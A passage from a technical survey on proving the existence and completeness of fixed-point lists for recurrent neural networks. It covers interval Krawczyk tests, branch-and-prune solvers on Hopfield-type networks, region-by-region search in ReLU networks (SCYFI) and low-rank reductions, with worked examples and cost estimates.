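Eigenvalues are easier to enclose when the matrix is symmetric. The software package *symveig* (2026) enclosed the eigenvalues of Hermitian matrices (the complex counterpart of symmetric ones) with up to 4,096 rows to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But trained recurrent weight matrices are rarely symmetric, and the eigenvalues of an asymmetric matrix can be much more sensitive to small changes in its entries.

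*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* describes trained networks that are candidates for such a proof. At the fixed points of its image classifier, the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the Jacobian has a median of 0.15 and never exceeds 0.95. These values are estimates from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian, and they have no error bounds. A proof would need an enclosure for each value, and the one at 0.95 leaves the least room for error.

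### Proofs in 2026

Software now carries out most of the procedure. In *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, Hénot and Takayasu (2026) give a tutorial for the Julia library RadiiPolynomial, using a system of three equations. They ignore the known formula for one equilibrium and start Newton's method at (1, 0, 1), from which it converges to about (0.67082, 0, 1). The program then proves that an exact equilibrium lies within 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the computed point.

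The tutorial computes one bound Z on ‖I − A·DF(x)‖ over a box of chosen radius R instead of separate bounds Z1 and Z2, which makes its method similar to the Krawczyk test. The proof then works for every radius from Y/(1 − Z) to R. The tutorial sets R to ten times Y, so it proves uniqueness only within about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. A larger R may help separate two neighboring fixed points.

The library also guards against the common mistake of treating a rounded number as exact. A decimal such as 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a program that stores it as an ordinary floating-point number proves a theorem about slightly different equations. If a calculation mixes floating-point numbers with intervals and the user hasn't declared those numbers exact, the library marks the result as not guaranteed.

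These proofs still depend on the correctness of the interval software and the hand-derived estimates. Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, reduce that dependence by proving the theorem in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A user supplies a certificate of finitely many rational numbers, and Lean verifies the bounds and the conclusion. Their worked examples are a power series for a square root and two initial value problems, one from the Lorenz system, so a recurrent network would need its own estimates for tanh.

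Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, certified equilibria of a machine-learning process that trains language models to agree with their own majority answer. This training tends to push all the probability onto one answer. Their simplified model follows the probabilities of 128 to 512 ordered answers, and an equilibrium is a set of probabilities that further training leaves unchanged. They wanted to find the exact strengths of exploration (a term that spreads probability over more answers) at which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge.

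The Jacobian is singular at a merger, so the usual test on the equilibrium equations fails there. The remedy is to treat the parameter as another unknown and add equations that require the Jacobian to be singular. For the tanh neuron with weight 2, the unknowns become the state x and the bias b, and the equations are

x = tanh(2x + b) and 2(1 − x²) = 1

One solution of the enlarged system is x = −1/√2 with b ≈ 0.533. The system's Jacobian is invertible there, so the test applies. Lessard used this method to prove that two mergers of fixed points occur in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, where the enlarged system has nine unknowns.

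The largest ring has 512 answers, and the corresponding system has 515 unknowns because Hwang and Hwang consider only equilibria symmetric about one answer. They ran a Krawczyk test with 256-bit numbers, which carry about 77 decimal digits, and located every merger to within 10⁻³⁹. Because the relevant matrix is symmetric, they could prove the signs of its eigenvalues with an interval version of Cholesky factorization, a standard test for whether all eigenvalues are positive. The computation took at most 11 seconds per merger.

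Such a proof provides little information about other solutions. For example, near an exploration strength of 0.0554, two mergers lie only about 0.00004 apart, and the numerical search could end at the wrong one. The signs of the eigenvalues distinguish the two, but only simulations support the claim that the certified merger belongs to the branch of equilibria that Hwang and Hwang wanted to follow.

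### Cost, and the rest of state space

Certifying one candidate takes a matrix inversion and a few matrix products, so the work grows roughly as n³. For 1,000 neurons, each operation needs on the order of a billion multiplications, which takes an ordinary computer about a second or less. By contrast, halving every side of the box [−1, 1]^1000 would give about 10³⁰¹ pieces to check. *Central configurations in planar n-body problem with equal masses* (2018) reports the same contrast for arrangements of bodies under gravity, where Krawczyk steps on small boxes seem to take polynomial time but the search over all possible arrangements scales poorly with the number of bodies. In that problem, the Krawczyk test is usually useless on boxes with sides longer than 0.01.

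Existence proofs can therefore handle networks of the sizes researchers train, but each proof covers only the ball around its candidate fixed point. For the two-neuron network, the square with half-width 0.27 covers about 2% of [−1, 1]², and the proof does not show whether there are fixed points in the other 98%.

Certifying points can, however, prove that a list is incomplete. A successful test shows that the Jacobian of F is invertible at the fixed point, so the point is nondegenerate. It also determines the point's index, which is the sign of the determinant of A. These two results make the index test for missing points rigorous. A complete list of nondegenerate fixed points has an odd length, so certifying all 26 points on Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop list as distinct fixed points would prove that the list is incomplete, without any check of their stability.

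## All fixed points of Hopfield-type networks with 4 to 12 neurons

Existence tests leave most of the state space unexamined. In *Interval methods for seeking fixed points of recurrent neural networks*, Kubica, Hoser and Wiliński (2020) ran branch-and-prune on the whole box [−1, 1]^n to enclose every fixed point of networks with 4, 8 and 12 neurons.

Their networks are of the Hopfield type, a classic design for associative memory. Such a network stores patterns as fixed points, and when it starts from a damaged pattern, it should settle at the nearest stored one. The original design uses neurons with only two values, 1 and −1, but these neurons can take any value in between. The update is

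x_i → tanh(½ Σ_j w_ij x_j)

so this is the familiar tanh network with no biases and with its weights halved. No neuron has a connection to itself.

The networks are trained by applying a single formula, the Hebb rule, without gradient descent. Each pattern is a list of 1s and −1s. For each one, the rule adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if they have the same sign and subtracts 1 if their signs differ. The first pattern is all 1s, the second is half 1s and half −1s, and the third has exactly two −1s. Since tanh never reaches 1 or −1, the network can at best have fixed points close to the patterns.

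### How the solver narrows the search

The solver, Kubica's HIBA_USNE, uses the same branch-and-prune scheme as the two-neuron example, but it has more ways to shrink or discard a box before splitting it.

The program begins by removing regions around Sobol points, a fixed sequence of points that fills a box more evenly than random points do. *Excluding Regions Using Sobol Sequences in an Interval Branch-and-Prune Method* (Kubica, 2014) describes this phase. At each point, the program evaluates one residual F_i. If the absolute values of F_i's slopes add up to at most L, F_i can't reach zero unless some coordinate changes by at least |F_i|/L, so the program can remove a cube of nearly that half-width around the point.

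With four neurons and one stored pattern, for example, every weight is 1 and

F₁ = x₁ − tanh((x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2)

The slopes add up to at most 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5. At the point (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), F₁ is about 1.135, so the cube with half-width 0.45 around it contains no fixed point. That one evaluation removes about 4% of the search box.

Consistency tests then shrink the remaining boxes by removing values of one coordinate that are impossible given the ranges of the others. If all four coordinates lie in [0.5, 1], the first equation limits x₁ to [tanh 0.75, tanh 1.5], or about [0.635, 0.905]. The same holds for the other three, and repeating the step shrinks the box toward a single point. *Presentation of a highly tuned multithreaded interval solver* (Kubica, 2015) describes a more thorough version, which searches inward from each end of a coordinate's interval for the first place where the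 residual could be zero. The program uses it only on boxes with at least one long side.

The solver then takes one of two kinds of Newton step. On large boxes, it takes a componentwise step, which uses one equation to narrow one coordinate and needs no matrix. On small boxes, it multiplies the whole system by an approximate inverse of the Jacobian at the box's center, so that each equation depends mainly on one coordinate. It then narrows the coordinates in turn, using each new interval immediately, as in the Gauss–Seidel method for linear equations. This second step, known as the Hansen–Sengupta operator, can also verify a box. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (Xu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more powerful than the Krawczyk operator.

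If none of this settles a box, the program cuts it in two.

### What the five runs proved

Kubica and colleagues ran the solver with 24 threads on a machine with two 12-core processors.

| Neurons | Patterns | Bisections | Time | Verified boxes | Undecided boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 37 | under 1 s | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 29,210 | 1 s | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 117 | under 1 s | 0 | 4 |
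| 8 | 3 | 41,899 | 2 s | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 245,816,596 | 12,107 s | 6 | 3 |

In every run, all fixed points lie in the listed boxes, but in different runs the solver proved different things about what those boxes contain.

For four neurons and one pattern, we can check the answer by hand. At a fixed point, each coordinate satisfies

2 artanh(x_i) + x_i = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The left side increases with x_i and the right side is the same for every neuron, so all four coordinates are equal. The equation then becomes x = tanh(1.5x), whose three solutions are 0 and about ±0.8586. The solver returned one box around each fixed point. It verified the boxes at 0 and 0.8586 but left the one at −0.8586 undecided.

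The fixed point at −0.8586 is no harder to verify than its mirror image, because reversing the sign of the state reverses the sign of F. A Krawczyk test on the larger box [−0.9, −0.8]⁴ gives about [−0.863, −0.854]⁴, which lies well inside, so the larger box contains exactly one fixed point. The solver's failure must therefore come from the particular boxes it tested. One common cause is a fixed point on or near the edge of a box, as happens with the origin in the two-neuron example when every cut halves a box. Xu and colleagues note that it is generally difficult to show that a test will eventually confirm a box, even one that contains exactly one solution.

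The run with four neurons and three patterns proved that every fixed point lies in one of four boxes, whose combined volume is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. All four boxes remained undecided, so the run did not prove that any of them contains a fixed point.

The boxes can't each contain a different fixed point. Like the flip-flop network, this one has no biases, so if the number of fixed points is finite, it must be odd. The paper doesn't give the positions of the −1s, but if they come last, the second and third patterns are both (1, 1, −1, −1). A calculation like the one above then gives three fixed points, at the origin and near ±(0.986, 0.986, −0.986, −0.986). If the second and third patterns are neither equal nor opposite, the origin is the only fixed point. Either way, there are more boxes than fixed points. A fixed point on an edge shared by two neighboring boxes can appear in both, and an undecided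 box can also be empty.

The run with eight neurons and three patterns proved all three claims. It ended with five verified boxes and none undecided, so the network has exactly five fixed points. Suppose again that the −1s come last. Two neurons with the same entries in every pattern must have equal values at a fixed point, by the argument used for one pattern, so the eight unknowns reduce to three. The five fixed points are then:

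- the origin
- a stable pair near plus and minus the third pattern
- an unstable pair, in which the first four neurons are at 0 and the last four are all at 0.986 or all at −0.986.

No fixed point lies near the first or second pattern, so the Hebb rule stored only one of the three. A numerical search could have suggested this by finding none near the other two, but only a complete list of fixed points can prove it.

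For twelve neurons, the six verified boxes prove that the network has at least six fixed points, and the symmetry raises this lower bound to seven. The exact number is not proved because three boxes are undecided. If the −1s come last, solving the reduced equations numerically gives nine well-separated fixed points, one for each box. Some are near the second and third patterns, but none are near the first.

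These proofs also depend on the solver having no errors. Xu and colleagues ran two other branch-and-prune solvers on a large collection of equations and found signs that one of them, IbexSolve, occasionally misses solutions.

Kubica and colleagues also tried the inverse task of finding weights that give a network chosen fixed points. The solver quickly proved that no weights can produce fixed points whose coordinates are all exactly 1 or −1. When they asked for four-neuron weights with a fixed point at 0.858 in every coordinate, they had to stop the program after three hours without a result.

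### Why four more neurons cost 6,000 times as much

With three patterns, going from four neurons to eight multiplied the number of bisections by about 360, and going from eight to twelve multiplied it by almost 5,900, a factor of nearly 9 for each extra neuron. Each bisection still took roughly 50 microseconds, so nearly all the extra time came from the larger number of boxes. If every four further neurons multiplied the time by 5,900 again, a network of 16 would take more than two years on the same machine, and one of 20 would take over 10,000 years. The number of stored patterns had far less effect, with the eight-neuron runs taking one second for one pattern and two seconds for three.

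Part of the reason is that every neuron receives input from all the others. With three patterns, every weight is ±1 or ±3, so on a box with sides of length 0.5, the argument of tanh ranges over an interval at least 0.75 wide in a four-neuron network and at least 2.75 wide in a twelve-neuron one. If that interval is centered on zero, tanh covers at least [−0.36, 0.36] with four neurons and [−0.88, 0.88] with twelve. The latter is nearly all of tanh's range, so the residual rules out very little.

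Splitting a box also helps less when a neuron has more inputs. If a neuron has 11 inputs with equally large weights, halving one side of the box narrows the range of the neuron's total input by only 1/22. Halving that range requires halving all 11 sides, which produces 2,048 boxes, compared with eight for a neuron with three inputs.

The initial exclusion phase becomes less effective for a similar reason. For twelve neurons and one pattern, the slopes of a residual can sum to as much as 6.5 and the residual is always below 2, so a cube from the formula above has a half-width below 0.31. Such a cube covers less than a millionth of the search box, although the solver then tries to enlarge it. In the twelve-neuron run, the solver generated 143 regions to exclude, and 3,869 boxes remained to be searched.

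The third cause is overestimation. Each coordinate appears only once in each residual, as in the two-neuron network, but testing the residuals separately can still fail to exclude a box that contains no fixed point. The Gauss–Seidel step combines the equations, but each coordinate then appears many times in the same formula, which widens the intervals.

Kubica and colleagues expect multilayer networks to scale better, because their neurons have fewer connections. A standard test problem in Kubica's 2014 paper gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Each of its equations involves at most seven variables, however many there are in total. The basic solver took 21 seconds for 12 variables and 6,911 seconds for 16, about 330 times as long. That is far less than a 6,000-fold increase, but still more than a factor of 4 per added variable.

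### Ways to search larger networks

A better test would track how the residuals depend on the same coordinates. Neural-network verifiers, programs that prove bounds on a network's output, do this with linear bounds, enclosing tanh over an interval between two straight lines instead of two constants.

The two-neuron network with both weights equal to 2 shows the difference. The residuals alone could not exclude the box [0.2, 0.5]², where both lie in about [−0.56, 0.12]. But tanh(2x) lies above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of [0.2, 0.5]:

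tanh(2x) ≥ 0.125 + 1.272x

Substituting this into both residuals and adding them gives

F₁ + F₂ ≤ −0.25 − 0.272(x₁ + x₂)

which is below −0.35 everywhere in the box. At a fixed point the sum would be zero, so the program can discard the whole box without splitting it. Adding the two original intervals gives [−1.12, 0.24], which proves nothing.

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes such bounds automatically. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists recurrent networks, tanh and sigmoid among the components it supports. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it tries to prove that a function is positive throughout a box, splits the box if the bounds are too loose, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural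 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that a later addition removes settled parts of a box and can greatly reduce the number of pieces. The verifier could run the exclusion tests in a fixed-point search, but the boxes around the fixed points would still need a Newton or Krawczyk test, and a strict proof would need outward rounding throughout.

Curved bounds are another option. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) wanted to find every input that maximizes the output of a feedforward network. Each input feeds many hidden neurons, so it appears many times in the formula for the output. They first tried Taylor models, which enclose a function in a polynomial plus an error interval, but the error intervals were extremely large on wide boxes. They then developed a different polynomial bound that is never looser than plain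 interval arithmetic.

Symmetry, where it exists, can shorten the search much more. Because fixed points come in mirror pairs, the program needs to search only half the box. The twelve-neuron network also contains groups of interchangeable neurons, which reduce its twelve unknowns to at most four. Its search took 12,107 seconds but could have been about as small as the four-neuron searches, which took less than a second. (Low-rank networks allow a related reduction.) But gradient descent rarely produces weights with such exact symmetries, and biases remove the mirror symmetry.

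The running time also depends on where the solver cuts. Kubica's solver avoids coordinates that the Newton step has just narrowed, and often cuts the one with the largest total effect on the equations. Like the exclusion phase, these refinements usually reduce the running time by a constant factor, and sometimes don't reduce it at all. In the 16-variable test problem, removing regions around 32 Sobol points reduced the time from 6,911 to 2,485 seconds, but the corresponding setting for 12 variables raised it from 21 to 25 seconds.

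Faster hardware has a similar limit. The search is easy to run in parallel because different processors can check different boxes. But if each added neuron multiplies the work by almost 9, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about three more neurons in the same time.

### Gated networks

GRUs and LSTMs, the most common gated designs, multiply parts of the state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the state itself. With a constant input, one common form of the GRU update is

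h → (1 − z)∘h + z∘tanh(W(r∘h) + b)

where ∘ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the gates z and r are sigmoid functions of h. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so h is a fixed point exactly when

h = tanh(W(r∘h) + b)

The gate z does not appear in the second equation, so all fixed points lie in [−1, 1]^n, as for a plain tanh network. The gate affects only their stability and how fast the state moves elsewhere. Its effect on speed can mislead a numerical search, because if z is 0.001 for every neuron, no state moves by more than 0.002 per step in any coordinate, even far from a fixed point. An interval test on the second equation avoids this problem.

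The other gate, r, makes the search harder. Each entry of r depends on all the coordinates of h, so every coordinate appears about n times in each residual, compared with once in the Hopfield-type network. This repetition widens the intervals, so the program has to split more boxes.

An LSTM has two state vectors, h and c. At a fixed point, c = i∘g/(1 − f) and h = o∘tanh(c), where the gates i, f and o and the candidate values g all depend on h. The entries of g lie between −1 and 1, so each entry of c is smaller than 1/(1 − f) in absolute value. If f can reach 0.99, c can range from −100 to 100, so the search region is bounded but can be large. Substituting the first equation into the second removes c and leaves n unknowns, each of which appears at least four times in every residual.

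α,β-CROWN can already bound the main ingredients, since *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) lists sigmoid, tanh and multiplication among the operations it supports. Even so, there seems to be no published list of fixed points for a GRU or an LSTM that comes with a proof of completeness.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

The same appears to be true of any smooth recurrent network trained by gradient descent, at least in the literature of 2025 and 2026, though a small example could easily have been missed. Work on trained networks still uses numerical search. For example, *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* starts a standard root-finding routine from randomly chosen states on the network's trajectories and accepts a point if its squared speed is at most 10⁻¹².

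The closest result is a set of existence proofs in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026). A recursive reasoner solves a puzzle by updating an internal state many times, and it can get stuck at an attractor that represents a wrong answer. To find out whether changing the input could remove such an attractor, Shi and colleagues trained six small networks, with states of 256 or 512 numbers, by gradient descent on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

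They then gradually changed the input from the original puzzle to one with an extra digit filled in. Along the way, a wrong attractor can merge with an unstable fixed point and vanish. To prove that this happens, they added the input parameter and an eigenvector to the unknowns, much as in the merger proofs described earlier. The largest systems had 1,025 unknowns. They searched numerically through 376 combinations of network, puzzle and digit and found 57 mergers. For 54 of these, they proved with interval arithmetic that the merger exists and that the answer there is wrong. For 51, they also proved that one of the two merging fixed points is an attractor.

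The network can still reach a wrong answer after a wrong attractor is removed. The extra digit was correct in 42 of the 51 cases. When Shi and colleagues restarted the network from its old wrong state, with the input just past the merger, it reached the correct solution in 31 of those 42 cases. In most of the other 11, it ended at a different wrong answer.

The proofs apply only near each merger, so they don't exclude other wrong attractors elsewhere in the state space. Only numerical tracking connects each merger to the state where the network originally got stuck. For the larger networks that solve full-size Sudoku puzzles and mazes, Shi and colleagues found similar mergers numerically but did not prove them.

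## Piecewise-linear and low-rank networks: solving region by region

For some ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, researchers have lists of fixed points that are complete apart from possible rounding errors. Within a region where no unit switches on or off, such a network acts as a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant), so finding a fixed point there means solving one system of linear equations, without cutting the region into smaller boxes.

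### Four patterns, three fixed points

Take two units that inhibit each other:

x₁ → 1 − 2 max(x₂, 0), x₂ → 1 − 2 max(x₁, 0)

A unit is on when its coordinate is positive. Two units have four on/off patterns, each corresponding to one linear region, here a quarter of the plane. For each pattern, we solve the fixed-point equations and check that the solution has that pattern, as Yang and colleagues did for the candidates from their search.

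| Units 1 and 2 | Equations | Solution | Signs match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off, off | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | (1, 1) | no |
| on, off | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 − 2x₁ | (1, −1) | yes |
| off, on | x₁ = 1 − 2x₂, x₂ = 1 | (−1, 1) | yes |
| on, on | x₁ = 1 − 2x₂, x₂ = 1 − 2x₁ | (1/3, 1/3) | yes |

The network has exactly three fixed points, since every state has one of the four patterns and each pattern's system has only one solution. The outer two are attractors and the middle one is unstable. The solution (1, 1) is a virtual fixed point because it solves the system for both units off, but both units are on at (1, 1).

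The same procedure works for n units and requires solving 2ⁿ linear systems. That is 4,096 systems for twelve units, whereas the interval solver of Kubica and colleagues needed almost 246 million bisections for a tanh network of that size. Twenty units give about a million systems, which is still easy, but forty give about a trillion and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

Solving by pattern also removes the need for a search box. The fixed points of a ReLU network may lie arbitrarily far from the origin because ReLU has no upper limit, but the linear regions cover the whole state space.

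### Borders and singular patterns

Rounding can still invalidate the proof when a solution lies close to the border of its region. If we change both weights in the example from −2 to −1.001, the on/off pattern gives the solution (1, −0.001), which is a fixed point. With −0.999 it gives (1, 0.001), which is not a fixed point. An error of about 0.001 in the second coordinate would give the wrong answer, and in a larger network the margin could be far smaller.

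Interval arithmetic handles most such cases. The program computes an interval for each coordinate of the solution, and if none contains zero, the signs are certain. If one does, the program can switch to exact fractions. Every stored weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so elimination with fractions gives the exact solution, although the fractions get longer as the network grows. Tanh networks can't use this method, because tanh of a nonzero fraction is never a fraction.

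Because ReLU is continuous, a solution exactly on the border between two regions satisfies the equations of both. The program has to either assign a ReLU input of zero to the same side every time, or accept the solution in both regions and remove the duplicate.

Singular systems need separate treatment. If both weights are −1, the two equations for the on/on pattern become the same equation, x₁ + x₂ = 1, and every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is fixed. A program that skips singular patterns and counts zero as off would report only the two endpoints, which it finds from the other patterns. A singular system can also have no solution, as for the single unit x → max(x, 0) + 1 when it is on. In either case, the program must check whether the system has solutions in the region. This is a linear programming problem, which the program can also solve in exact fractions. The complete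 list may contain segments as well as points.

### SCYFI: jumping to the pattern of the last solution

For networks with too many patterns to test, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points). It applies to step-by-step networks of the form

x → Ax + W max(x, 0) + b

where A is a diagonal matrix. The search for fixed points has four steps:

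1. Pick an on/off pattern at random.
2. Solve its linear system.
3. If the signs of the solution match the pattern, record a fixed point and start again.
4. If they don't match, switch to the pattern of the solution and return to step 2.

In the two-unit example, starting with both units off gives (1, 1), where both are on. The on/on pattern then gives the fixed point (1/3, 1/3).

The algorithm also finds k-cycles, in which the network repeatedly visits k distinct states in the same order. Like fixed points, cycles can be attractors. To find one, the algorithm picks a pattern for each of the k steps, combines the k affine maps into one, and solves for a state that the combined map leaves unchanged. It then checks that the signs at all k states match the chosen patterns.

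Eisenmann and colleagues compared SCYFI with a search that tests combinations of patterns in random order without repeats. For n units and cycles of length k there are 2^(nk) combinations. If m of them succeed, the expected number of tests up to the first success is

(2^(nk) + 1)/(m + 1)

The formula holds because the m successes divide the failures into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. With 20 units and a single fixed point, finding it takes about 524,000 tests on average. Finding every fixed point requires all 2^(nk) tests.

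SCYFI was much faster in the published tests. In two-unit networks, the number of combinations it tried before finding its first k-cycle grew only linearly with k. For larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues built test cases around a known fixed point and counted the regions SCYFI searched before finding it. When the weights were about as large as in typical trained networks, the count grew roughly as the square of the number of units. With small weights and a stable fixed point, it hardly grew. These counts measure how soon SCYFI finds one point, so they don't show how many others it would miss.

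The paper also proves fast convergence for two special classes of network. In both, the norms of A and W add up to less than 1, which makes the network a contraction. A contraction has only one fixed point and reaches it when run forward, so the proof doesn't cover networks with several memories.

### A network trained on a neuron's voltage

Eisenmann and colleagues also applied SCYFI to a network trained on membrane-voltage recordings from a rodent cortical neuron. The network has six state variables and a hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, which allows 2²⁰ patterns. SCYFI found several fixed points and cycles, including a stable 39-cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. Testing every sequence of 39 patterns would require solving 2⁷⁸⁰ (about 10²³⁵) linear systems.

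Verifying a sequence that SCYFI proposes requires solving one linear system and checking the signs at 39 states. With error bounds on the solution, this would prove that the cycle exists, but it wouldn't rule out cycles that the search missed.

The search also helped explain a sudden jump in the training error. A fixed point of a ReLU network can disappear by moving to infinity. For example, the single unit x → a max(x, 0) + 1 has a fixed point at 1/(1 − a), which grows without bound as a approaches 1 from below and no longer exists at a = 1. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the training gradient becomes infinite when a stable fixed point or cycle vanishes in this way. In the cortical-neuron network, they traced the jump to such an event, after which the simulated voltage diverged and the network lost the behavior it had learned.

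### What a finite run can miss

SCYFI can miss a fixed point if very few starting patterns lead to it. In the two-unit example, two of the four patterns lead to (1/3, 1/3), but only one leads to each attractor. Ten unconnected copies of this network have 20 units and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed points. A random start leads to the point with every pair at (1/3, 1/3) about once in 1,024 tries, and to any given attractor about once in a million. Simulation would easily reach the attractors, but not a saddle with nine pairs at attractors and one at (1/3, 1/3). A random SCYFI start leads to a given saddle of this kind about once in 524,000 tries.

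Some starts lead nowhere. Consider the network

x₁ → 2 max(x₁, 0) − 2 max(x₂, 0) + 1, x₂ → 2 max(x₂, 0) − 1

which has fixed points at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). With both units off, the solution is (1, −1), so the search switches to the on/off pattern. The solution there is (−1, −1), which sends it back to off/off, and it would alternate between the two forever. SCYFI therefore limits the number of jumps and then restarts from a new random pattern.

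SCYFI's general convergence guarantee also relies on the restarts. With enough of them, the random starts will almost surely include every pattern, and a start at a fixed point's own pattern succeeds immediately. A network of 20 units has 1,048,576 patterns. Drawing one given pattern with 99% probability takes about 4.8 million restarts, and drawing all of them with the same probability takes about 19 million. Testing each pattern once takes less computation and is certain to cover them all. A shorter run of SCYFI returns genuine fixed points, apart from rounding, but doesn't prove that the list is complete.

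*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) nevertheless describes the 2023 method as locating fixed points and cycles in polynomial time. No method can list all of them in polynomial time in general, because the list can be exponentially long, as it is for unconnected copies of the two-unit network. The paper starts from fixed points and cycles to compute their stable and unstable manifolds, the surfaces along which states approach or leave them. Some of these surfaces separate starting states that lead to different attractors, so missing a saddle could leave one of these boundaries undetected.

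### Low rank: 5,051 regions instead of 10³⁰

A complete search of a large ReLU network becomes feasible if its weight matrix has low rank. Pals and colleagues, in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, fitted such networks to brain recordings from humans, rats and a monkey. Without noise or input, the model is

dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x), with J = MNᵀ

where φ turns x_i into max(x_i − h_i, 0), so unit i is on when x_i exceeds its threshold h_i. The matrices M and N have n rows, one for each unit, and only R columns. R is the rank of J.

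At a fixed point, x = MNᵀφ(x). If we write z for the R numbers Nᵀφ(x), then x = Mz and

z = Nᵀφ(Mz)

So every fixed point lies in an R-dimensional part of the state space, and the n equations reduce to R. Most on/off patterns never occur in that part.

For R = 2, the states z form a plane, and each unit switches on or off along one straight line in it. The first line divides the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first and adds two more. A new line that crosses k earlier ones at separate points is cut into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. So n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 100 units this is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on/off patterns in the full network.

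In R dimensions the lines become hyperplanes, and the same argument gives a recursion. A new hyperplane adds as many regions as the earlier ones cut out within it, and it has one dimension fewer. The result is a maximum of

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, R)

regions, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of n. The full proof uses Zaslavsky's theorem, which counts the regions for any arrangement of hyperplanes.

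To use this bound, the program has to find out which patterns occur:

1. Choose R units and solve for the state z at which all of them are exactly at their thresholds.
2. Check which of the other units are on at that state.
3. Record the 2^R patterns that result from setting the chosen units on or off in every combination.
4. Repeat for every choice of R units.
5. Solve the fixed-point equations for each distinct pattern, and keep the solution if its pattern matches.

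Every region has at least one corner where R hyperplanes meet, so the first four steps find every pattern. For 100 units and rank 2, these steps require solving 4,950 systems of two equations, and the last step requires solving up to 5,051 more, or about 10,000 in total.

This assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position, which means that every R of them meet at exactly one point and no more than R meet at any point. Trained networks rarely violate this exactly, but hand-designed ones can. For example, if R = 2 and every threshold is zero, all the lines pass through the origin, and n lines make at most 2n regions. The origin is then the only corner, and every unit is at its threshold there, so step 2 can't determine which units are on. Pals and colleagues extend the method to such cases by also considering where fewer than R hyperplanes meet.

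Near-exceptions are a risk for a strict proof. If three lines almost meet at a point, a rounding error in step 2 can give the third unit the wrong state, and the program could then omit a small region. A proof that no fixed point was missed therefore needs exact or interval arithmetic in the search for patterns as well as in the final check. The published pseudocode compares computed numbers directly, without error bounds.

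### How the cost grows with the rank

For a fixed rank R, doubling the number of units multiplies the number of regions by about 2^R. Raising the rank is more expensive. For 100 ReLU units, the maximum is:

| Rank | Regions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 12 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For the real recordings, Pals and colleagues used a clipped ReLU, which stops rising at a second threshold. Each unit then contributes two parallel hyperplanes, so the term C(n, r) in the sum is multiplied by 2^r. For 100 units and rank 2, the maximum number of regions rises to 20,001. Their rank-3 networks for EEG (electrical signals from the scalp) had 512 units, which gives at most about 178 million regions. Solving three equations in each region is feasible. They also fitted a rank-12 network to recordings from a rat, but a complete search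 at that rank is infeasible even for 100 units.

The same geometry applies to the network trained on a cortical neuron's voltage. Its 20 hidden units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 on/off patterns, but their 20 hyperplanes divide the six-dimensional state space into at most 60,460 regions, so at least 94% of the patterns never occur. Listing all its fixed points would require finding the regions and solving at most 60,460 systems of six equations. Listing all its cycles this way would still be infeasible, because 60,460 regions allow about 10¹⁸⁶ sequences of length 39.

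### A list of 17 fixed points

Pals and colleagues applied their method to a rank-2 network trained to remember an angle, which it had to keep reporting after the brief pulse encoding it ended. The trained network had 17 fixed points, which approximated a ring. These could be eight attractors and eight saddles around an unstable center, which would give an index sum of 8 − 8 + 1 = 1, but this arrangement is a guess.

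They then gave SCYFI the same number of matrix inversions their own method had used. In 20 runs, it generally failed to find all 17 points. On a similar network with 128 units, also with 17 fixed points, SCYFI didn't find them all before the experiment ended. The comparison counts matrix inversions, not seconds, so it doesn't show which program runs faster. SCYFI can need fewer inversions on other networks, and provably does on some contractions.

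Pals and colleagues suspect that SCYFI fails here because its random starts keep leading to the same few patterns. Eisenmann and colleagues had observed a similar narrowing in their own networks and thought it explained SCYFI's speed, since the search quickly settled in the regions that contained fixed points. The two explanations are compatible, because rapid narrowing can help the search find some fixed point quickly while making rarely reached ones harder to find.

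For networks of moderate rank, Pals and colleagues suggest first computing the patterns that can occur and then starting SCYFI only from those. This improved SCYFI's results in both comparisons. However, it reduces computation by a limited amount, because finding the patterns already requires solving about half the linear systems in a complete search. For 100 units and rank 2, that is 4,950 of about 10,000 systems, and solving the rest would give a complete list of fixed points.

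### Smooth networks of low rank

The reduction from n equations to R doesn't depend on ReLU. For a tanh network with J = MNᵀ, every fixed point also satisfies

z = Nᵀ tanh(Mz)

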